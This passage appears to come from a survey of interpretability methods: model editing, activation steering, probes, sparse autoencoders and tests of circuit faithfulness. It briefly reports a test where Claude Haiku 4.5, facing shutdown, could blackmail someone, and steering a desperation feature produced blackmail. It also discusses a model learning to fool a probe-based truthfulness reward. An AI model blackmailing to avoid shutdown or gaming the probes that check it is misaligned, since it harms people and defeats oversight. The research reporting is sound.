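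The edits worked well, carrying over to reworded prompts and leaving answers about similar subjects mostly unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, inserted every new fact, but the model then gave wrong answers on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly the location that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how facts are stored.

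Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noticed that this comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an individual fact that traces to layer 17 should be easier to edit there. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

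The 94.7% is probably due in large part to the last layer, because edits averaged above 96% of the maximum score at every other layer tested. But this also weakens the original argument, since an edit that succeeds almost anywhere is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the chosen spot. Edits probably succeed at so many layers because every later layer reads the residual stream, so a developer can overwrite an answer from many places, including places that had little to do with producing it. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that resembled tracing more closely. In one, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but a developer would still have done better to ignore them and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

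### Better maps, and maps that go out of date

One reply is that causal tracing finds the wrong parts of the network. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that methods which measure only the effect on the output tend to pick out the parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer. They looked instead for the earlier parts that retrieve the fact. They trained probes at every layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply, since those layers add the sport to the athlete's representation. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

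In three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, these edits to the retrieval stage were more robust than edits guided by causal tracing or edits to the whole network. They were the only edits that still worked to any useful degree when the question was made multiple-choice. The team also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models edited by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the knowledge the edits were meant to remove, and those edited at the retrieval stage recovered about 20%. This is good evidence that knowing how a network recalls a fact can help a developer change it, even if knowing which parts affect the output doesn't. The relearning result comes from only one of the team's tasks, though, because on the others every version relearned too easily or not at all. When the team changed a whole sport at once instead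 of selected athletes, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well.

A more troubling problem is that fine-tuning can change which parts of a model perform a task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the circuits for a range of tasks while fine-tuning two open models. The circuits changed a good deal, even for tasks the model had already mastered, and the attention parts changed much more than the MLP parts. A developer who trains only the circuit they located may therefore freeze weights that the repaired behaviour would need.

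Chen and colleagues checked this by training the 800 weight matrices that their method had located. As a control, which every study of this kind should include, they separately trained 800 matrices chosen at random in the same proportions of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, training the located matrices beat training the whole network, but training random ones did about as well. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. For unlearning, the result depended on what was being removed. For biological knowledge, the model gave wrong answers on 73.6% of questions after the located matrices were trained and 71.6% after random ones were. Training the located matrices also preserved slightly more of the model's other abilities. For induction, the pattern-copying skill that depends on attention heads, the corresponding error rates were 95.5% and 95.2%.

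So knowing the location gave a small advantage for knowledge stored in MLP layers and almost none for a skill that depends on attention. This is discouraging for the refusal example, because Maskey and colleagues traced those refusals to late attention heads. Chen and colleagues didn't test refusals, but a developer would be wise to include the random control before concluding that the map helped. In one trial, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model, located the circuit in the fine-tuned version, and used that circuit to guide a fresh round of training. This worked much better on arithmetic, but it isn't yet practical because the developer has to fine-tune the model once just to locate the circuit.

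Later work still distinguishes between the parts of a model that are involved in a behaviour and the parts that are good places to change it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, combines causal tracing with tests on the weights to decide which MLP layers to train when a model has to forget a person. The chosen layers mattered for forgetting that person selectively. But *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns facts, because a fact has an obvious subject, relation and answer. A habit such as refusing too readily has none of these. Earlier studies also found gradual and then catastrophic forgetting as edits accumulate, which prompted research on the effects of many edits, including *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

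Zhang and colleagues collect more than 200 papers that use interpretability to improve models, in eight areas from safety and bias to multilingual ability and efficient training. The number of papers in an area is a poor guide to how well its repairs work. A repair has stronger support if researchers compared changing the located parts with changing an equal number of others, tried reworded inputs, and checked for damage elsewhere. By these criteria, the best-supported repairs are changes to factual knowledge in MLP layers, though their advantage over changing other parts depends heavily on how the researchers found the layers.

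### When a model seems to know more than it says

Instead of permanently editing the weights, a developer can steer the model's activations on each run. This looks especially promising when the model already seems to contain the right answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested steering on medical triage. They gave models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 256 of the cases benign and 144 hazardous, with problems such as drug interactions and obstetric emergencies. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose open model, caught 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

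The model's activations appeared to contain far more information about hazards. A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.982, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case 98.2% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

The team then tried to use that information to improve the models' answers. In Qwen, they raised the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases the model had caught. They also took the average activation for caught hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22 or 23. They count these two layers as separate methods, but the steps are nearly identical. Finally, they tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical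 concepts that a user can turn up or down. Steerling had caught 47 of the physician-written hazards used for this test and missed 85.

| Change | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: 20 SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
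| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The best result for Qwen still left 60 misses. Of the fixed-size adjustments to Steerling's hazard concepts, switching them off worked best, but switching off random concepts did no worse. This seems to have disturbed the model generally and corrected some answers by chance. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that current methods can't reliably turn into action.

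#### How much did the probe find?

The conclusion depends on what the probe detected. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients, so a probe could score well partly by telling physician-written cases from real ones. Ranking every physician-written case above every real one, using no other information, would give an AUROC of about 0.83.

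Basu and colleagues don't report a test within each source, which would have shown directly whether the probe did more than recognise the source. However, their overall result sets a rough lower limit on how well it did within each one. Pairing every hazard with every benign case gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked roughly 670 of them the wrong way round. Physicians wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if every mistake fell among those, the probe would still have ranked about 92% of them correctly, so it did much more than recognise the source. (This is approximate, because the team measured the AUROC by cross-validation.) The lower limit is much weaker for the real messages, which included only 12 hazards. The probe could have ranked as few as about 70% of those pairs correctly.

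It is less clear that the model itself had worked out what the probe detected. As with the refusal probe that Maskey and colleagues doubted, a probe did nearly as well at the first layer, scoring 0.964. Each probe used activations averaged over all the words in the case, so it may largely have picked up vocabulary that physicians use to describe emergencies. A classifier trained on the text alone would have shown how much the activations added, but the study doesn't report one. The result supports using probes to read information about hazards from the activations, but it gives little reason to think that the model had recognised the hazards and failed to act.

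The model's failure was also smaller than it first seemed. The team scored answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", but Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a better list of phrases, the misses fell from 79 to 39. The team argues that the original list affected steered and unsteered answers equally, so it shouldn't bias the comparison. But if about half of the misses were already acceptable answers, some "corrections" may only have changed the wording, and it is hard to say what share of the real errors steering fixed. The headline gap of 53 percentage points also compares two different measures, because it subtracts the share of hazards caught from an AUROC. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the probe scored 96% and the model scored 70% with the original phrase list.

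#### How good were the repairs?

The SAE's failure is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The team had to train its own SAE on only 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of the SAE's 16,384 features were active on each token. The sparsest published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models have around ten active features out of 131,000. In the triage SAE, 3,695 features were significantly associated with hazards, which suggests that the information was spread across many features. Raising 20 of them to a level they typically reach in caught cases may have been too small a change. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, which is possible, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

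The result for the strongest vector may look better than it should. The team tested the vector on the same 65 caught and 79 missed hazards it had used to calculate it. It ran out of computing time before it could try a random direction at strength 10, although a random direction did clearly worse than the vector at strength 5. The main comparison also doesn't count new false alarms among the 256 benign cases. A vector that made the model more likely to raise the alarm on any message would also correct misses, so a clinic would need to know how many harmless messages the model had started to flag.

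The finding is narrower than the title suggests, but still useful. Steering at one layer did not fix most of the recorded misses, and a probe's accuracy gave the team no reliable way to correct the model.

### A good detector can be a poor control

A larger comparison found the same split between reading and control. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, a method had to recognise text that contained a given concept. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A judge model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the request ($r$) and for fluency ($u$), and the team combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

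$$S=\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/u}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero. This penalises a method that makes the model mention baseball in every sentence instead of answering the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning applied to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
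| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer. Choosing SAE features for their accuracy as detectors greatly improved detection and made steering very slightly worse. (A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, another reminder that a high AUROC can owe a lot to vocabulary.)

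For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The concept adds 1 to $x_1$, while something unrelated adds the same random amount to both. The best detector is $x_1-x_2$, because the unrelated part cancels. But a developer who steers along that detector's direction, $(1,-1)$, also lowers $x_2$, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is $(1,0)$, which is the change the concept makes. A probe learns whatever helps it tell cases apart, and some of that has nothing to do with how the model represents the concept.

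SAEs performed poorly partly because of how their features were labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with ones based on the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the features whose activity best matched a tag and chose the steering strength separately for each. On several of the sites, SAE steering then did about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, though still worse than prompting. The comparison somewhat favours SAEs because it includes only concepts for which the SAE turned out to have a good feature, and a developer trying to fix a particular problem can't choose the concept that way.

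Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful to researchers who want to check what a feature does. Wu and colleagues similarly found that stronger steering always made models worse at following the request. Prompting has an advantage in such a test, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Still, for someone who just wants a different answer, a sentence in the prompt is the first thing to try. Neither study shows how steering compares on a fault that prompting has failed to fix, and making a model mention baseball is easier than removing an unwanted behavior.

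### Predicting which features will work

A feature's connections might show whether suppressing it will change the model's answer, even when its label doesn't. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results that Anthropic published in May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give the example of a model that answers "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Two features active on the prompt both respond to text about the colour green and directly favour green-related words. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

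The two features feed different later features. The one that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that stand for colours in web pages. The three researchers therefore predicted that this second feature would matter when the model was asked for a hex code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

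They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature directly favours helped very little (0.446). Adding the later connections as well brought the score to 0.355, a modest improvement on a small test. The first score is more striking because features are usually named from the texts that activate them, and it suggests that, as with the John neuron, what activates a part can be a poor guide to what it does.

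The same approach helped with a more serious behaviour. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it faces shutdown and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. It normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation instead of just discussing it. Strengthening that feature was the only change that led to blackmail. As with other steering results, this doesn't show that the feature contributes when a model blackmails someone without steering, or that suppressing it would prevent that.

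### Using internals during training

A developer can also use internal measurements to influence what the model learns. Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, are one way to do this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make one. The developer describes a trait, such as flattery, in ordinary language. An automated process collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and takes the difference between the two averages:

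$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The developer keeps the trait's vector from the layer where it steers the model most strongly. Subtracting that vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, which can undo a personality change that fine-tuning caused.

More surprisingly, a developer can also *add* the unwanted vector during fine-tuning. Suppose the training answers are flattering. Ordinarily, the model would fit them partly by changing its weights so that its activations shift towards flattery. If the developer supplies that shift from outside, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training, and ideally the model has learned the rest of the material without the flattery. This suits faults like the emergent misalignment described earlier, where narrow training data changed a model's whole character. However,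 the developer has to anticipate the trait, and the model might still learn it along a direction the vector doesn't cover.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used a model's internal activations to decide which behaviour to reward. They wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking every claim with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, so they checked a sample this way and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma must keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score the result, and training rewards the withdrawals and corrections that score well. Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800 to run, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model.

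The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of this gain depends on keeping the probes running after training. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from the model writing more carefully after a correction was inserted partway through its answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the remaining 10.

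The side effects appear small. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vague. Occasionally, repeated corrections turned an answer into nonsense. The same checking system supplied the probes' training labels and judged the final results, so both could contain the same errors, although the team also audited both by hand. Few other uses of interpretability to improve a model report gains and drawbacks so fully. However, the method used only probes, without needing a circuit, and corrected the model by training it on the probes' outputs.

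The main danger of this approach is that the model will learn to satisfy the probe instead of telling the truth. If the reward depended on the model's own activations, training could raise it by changing how the model represents false claims. The model would then make just as many false claims, and the probe would no longer detect them reliably. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. Training could then change the text but not the network that the probes measured.

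This closes one route to evasion, but the new model could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy accepts. The team found no sign of this. The stronger model judged more of the corrections successful as training went on, and the reward probes worked equally well on the new model's activations. But the probes had learned from the stronger model's verdicts, so false corrections that both accepted could go unnoticed. Training lasted only 360 steps, and the team accepts that further optimisation might make evasion easier than honesty. The team also never trained the model against the two probes that detect false claims. Those probes still missed about four in ten false claims, but training had not directly rewarded the model for evading them.

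## How can a developer check that an explanation is true?

Suppose a developer concludes that a few late attention heads carry "kill" to the last position of the sentiment request, where neurons raise the score of "Sorry". Switching off the heads stops the refusal, but the explanation can still be false. Other heads may matter just as much. The intervention may have put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, or a quite different set of parts may pass the same tests. Some methods also produce a convincing explanation for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have run into all of these problems and have a test for each, though some of the tests are weak.

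### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by isolating it. They let its parts run normally, replace the activations everywhere else, and see how much of the behaviour survives. This gives a score for faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Like $D$ in activation patching, $m$ is the difference between the scores of two answers. $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced. Suppose the two answers are "Sorry" and an ordinary first word, and that $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with every part replaced (these numbers are invented). Faithfulness is then $(3+1)/(4+1)=0.8$.

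A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, a researcher removes the same part from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results. Suppose removing head A lowers the circuit's score from 3 to −1 but the whole model's score only from 4 to 3.5, because head B, which isn't in the circuit, can do the same work. The two results are 4.5 apart, so the circuit is incomplete even though its faithfulness is 0.8.

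Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Suppose the developer adds head B, which raises the circuit's score to 3.2. Removing only head A now lowers the score to 3.1, and removing only B lowers it to 3, so a developer who tested the heads one at a time would discard both as unnecessary. But removing both lowers the score to −1. A part therefore counts as needed if removing it changes the score substantially once some other parts have been removed.

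None of these scores tests whether the parts do what the developer says they do. To test that, Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, in which a researcher replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a head carries only the information "there is a violent verb here", its activation from a prompt about stabbing should work equally well in the prompt about killing. If the refusal changes, the label is wrong or incomplete.

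### Parts that compensate

Head B has real counterparts in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a few "name mover" heads that copy the right name. When they removed those heads, backup heads copied the name instead, and heads that had made the right name less likely did so less strongly.

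Testing one head at a time largely misses the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports two ways of ranking the heads. Ranking them by how much removing each one damaged the intact model barely separated the eight known backups from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. Ranking them by how much their importance grew once the three main name movers were removed gave 0.94. So after finding the parts that seem responsible for a refusal, a developer should remove them and search again.

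*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether such heads are backups that become active only after a failure. It presents evidence that the opposing parts are already active in the intact model and that their activity depends on the parts they oppose. Suppose the name movers add 6 to the right answer's score and an opposing part, or counterweight, subtracts 2. Removing the name movers takes away the 6, but the counterweight then stops subtracting its 2, so the score falls by only 4. This looks like self-repair, although no part has taken over the job. A developer who wants to remove an unwanted refusal needs to know the difference, because disabling a true backup would help, while disabling a counterweight would probably make the refusal stronger.

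### Scores that change with the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on what the researcher removes and what replaces it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the name-copying circuit's score changed when researchers ablated connections instead of whole components, and that replacing activations with ones from other prompts generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

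A developer might not mind if every score shifted together and the best circuit still came first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best circuit does come first. They made many circuits of equal size by swapping some of the parts in published circuits for others, then compared each circuit's faithfulness with the quality of its answers on 100 new prompts.

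In one task, the model had to complete a span of years with a later year. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits got the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs. With zeros as replacements, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance, and the wrongly favored circuits scored about 25 percentage points lower on the new prompts. But zeros were more reliable than averages when the published name-copying circuit was compared with altered versions. There, the worse circuit scored higher in 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

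The problem also affects circuits that nobody altered by hand. In pairs of circuits found by four automatic search methods, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, even with activations from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the unusual inputs that a circuit's parts receive when everything around them changes. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 wrong rankings they selected for this test.

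Their reference measure isn't neutral either, because it also replaces the parts missing from each circuit with activations from other prompts. The results show that two reasonable measures often disagree, but it is less clear from them which circuit is closer to the real mechanism. Still, a developer choosing between two similar circuits shouldn't rely on a single faithfulness score.

### Explanations of random networks

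In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed the fish photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It collects cases in which attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own example, a probe predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of a version of BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but it still turned different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn from those vectors which words tend to appear in bad reviews.

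The remedy is to run the same method on many random networks and count how often they do as well as the trained one. If $k$ of $B$ random networks match or beat it, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the customary 0.05 if none of them matches.

In this test with 100 random BERTs, sentiment probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they could not be distinguished from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The test can also support a claim, as it did for probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names. On Pythia-160m, a small trained model, these probes clearly beat the random versions in the final layers. But much of that information was already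 in the vectors for the words, so training had added less than the raw score suggested.

This control would suit the medical triage probe described earlier, which did nearly as well at the first layer as at layer 23. A probe that fails the test gives no good evidence that training put the information in the activations, though the information may still be there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper, acknowledges that comparison with a randomly weighted model is an easy test for an explanation to pass. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the model, and each control tests something slightly different. The paper also recommends reporting how much an explanation varies with the random seed, the dataset and the type of ablation, just as clinical trials report a margin of error.

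#### The case of sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a text activated that feature.

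For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. So the descriptions captured a pattern, but often a very simple one. In the random networks, one feature responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". In later layers, the trained network's features responded to a wider range of words, as a developer would hope if they represented abstract concepts. The usual score doesn't measure this range.

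One reply is that a random network does perform a simple computation, keeping different words apart, and that the SAE describes it correctly. Another is that the result doesn't hold for every model. A 2023 study of one-layer models found that the scores did separate trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, though it narrowed as the models grew. SAEs trained on chess-playing models also found far more structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess is a poor guide to language, since useful chess concepts need not be rare. They accept that SAEs may learn something from trained models, but argue that a high average score doesn't show it.

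Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but randomised parts of the SAE. These partly randomised SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

One of the three weakened versions was only partly random, so it could still learn a good deal. It let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, the feature's direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction at right angles to the starting one. In the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model used, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one.

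Their test on artificial data avoids this weakness. They built vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, and trained four kinds of SAE to find them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A developer looking for the cause of an unusual fault may well need one of the rare features.

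### One small network, 45,543 explanations

Even when an explanation passes every control described so far, a different explanation may also fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and accept either.

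The team first ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 complete readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two specific algorithms and searching for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A match counted only if swapping a neuron's state between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different ways of matching them to neurons in total. The test therefore couldn't single out one explanation, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

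Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since a working circuit can often gain a connection and still work. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of the problem, in which two circuits both reproduce a behaviour but share few connections. This form should worry a developer more, because they would make repairs in different places depending on which circuit they used.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example of two explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally small and simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

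An intervention can distinguish between rival explanations. If a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. If only B mattered, the output would still follow $X$ and would be 0 whenever $X$ is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both neurons. Further interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the rival explanations.

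#### Does this happen in language models?

The evidence for language models is less complete because nobody can list every circuit in one. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But the number fell when one network had to learn several logic functions at once, up to four. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so counts from single-task networks may overstate the problem for them.

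*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites earlier work that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all of them small and faithful. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on two variants of the same task each worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. The model may handle the variants differently, in which case both circuits could be right about their own prompts. A circuit found with one wording of a refused request may therefore not explain why the model refuses another wording.

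### Is one useful explanation enough?

If two explanations fit equally well, a developer should report both, treat only what they agree on as established, and look for an experiment where they predict different results. But the developer may not need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one, as long as it lets people predict and control what the model does. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

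This is a good reply as long as the explanation has correctly predicted the effects of the kind of intervention the developer plans. In the example with two copies, the A-only explanation predicts every ordinary output correctly, but a developer who relied on it and disabled A to stop the output would find it unchanged.

The same reply came up in a dispute over interpretability illusions. In 2023, researchers warned that patching a direction can change a model's answer through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use for the task. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for dangerous requests and −1 for safe ones, but no later layer uses it. The second makes the model refuse when it is high, through later layers that use it, but it is 0 for all of these requests.

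Now the researcher patches the direction $(1,1)$ from a dangerous request, $(1,0)$, into a safe one, $(-1,0)$. The patch copies the amount of that direction and leaves the rest alone, which gives

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model refuses. The model never used the direction to carry information about danger to the refusal, although this result makes it look that way. Patching the two numbers separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch has any effect. Later layers ignore the first number, and the second is 0 in both requests.

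Defenders of one method for finding such directions replied, in part, that its explanations could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the debate resolves once each side states what the explanation is for. That seems right for steering, where a dormant pathway works as well as any other, but it doesn't help with diagnosis. In the example, something else in the model causes its real refusals, and editing this direction would leave that cause in place.

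### Which methods find known causes?

Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* so researchers could compare methods on the same tasks, which include the name-copying problem, two-digit arithmetic and school science questions. For each method, the team measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and averages how far the scores are from 1. A low average means even small circuits behave much like the model. The team also trained one model to contain a circuit they had designed, so they could check whether a method found the right connections.

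| Method | Distance: names, GPT-2 small | Distance: hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Designed circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching in several steps, on inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching in several steps, on activations | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
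| Similarity between connected parts | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which takes much less compute than patching it. The multi-step version on inputs did best on average. Most methods easily beat a random choice, so they find something real. But patching every connection, the most direct method, had the lowest distance on the names task and did worse than random on the designed circuit. The researchers had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. It is hard to say more from only one designed circuit.

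Another part of *MIB* tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in $17+25=42$. A researcher replaces the features that supposedly hold it with their values from $30+47$, where nothing carries. If they do hold it, the answer should become 32. Features trained using the proposed algorithm generally did best, and SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector. No method found good evidence of a carried 1 (results were at chance for Gemma 2 and only slightly better for Llama), so these models may not add the way people learn to at school.

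For this part, the team left out every example the model got wrong. That makes the results easier to interpret, but they provide little evidence of how well the methods would explain a fault.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Averaging several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to another. No entry did best across all tasks and models. The filtering method matched or beat the best earlier scores on several tasks, but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for basic attribution patching. None of the new circuit methods has a published score on the designed circuit.

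More flexible ways of extracting features raised the score for finding the variable that represents a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. The organisers warn that a flexible enough extractor can find variables the model doesn't contain, so they ask for more controls.

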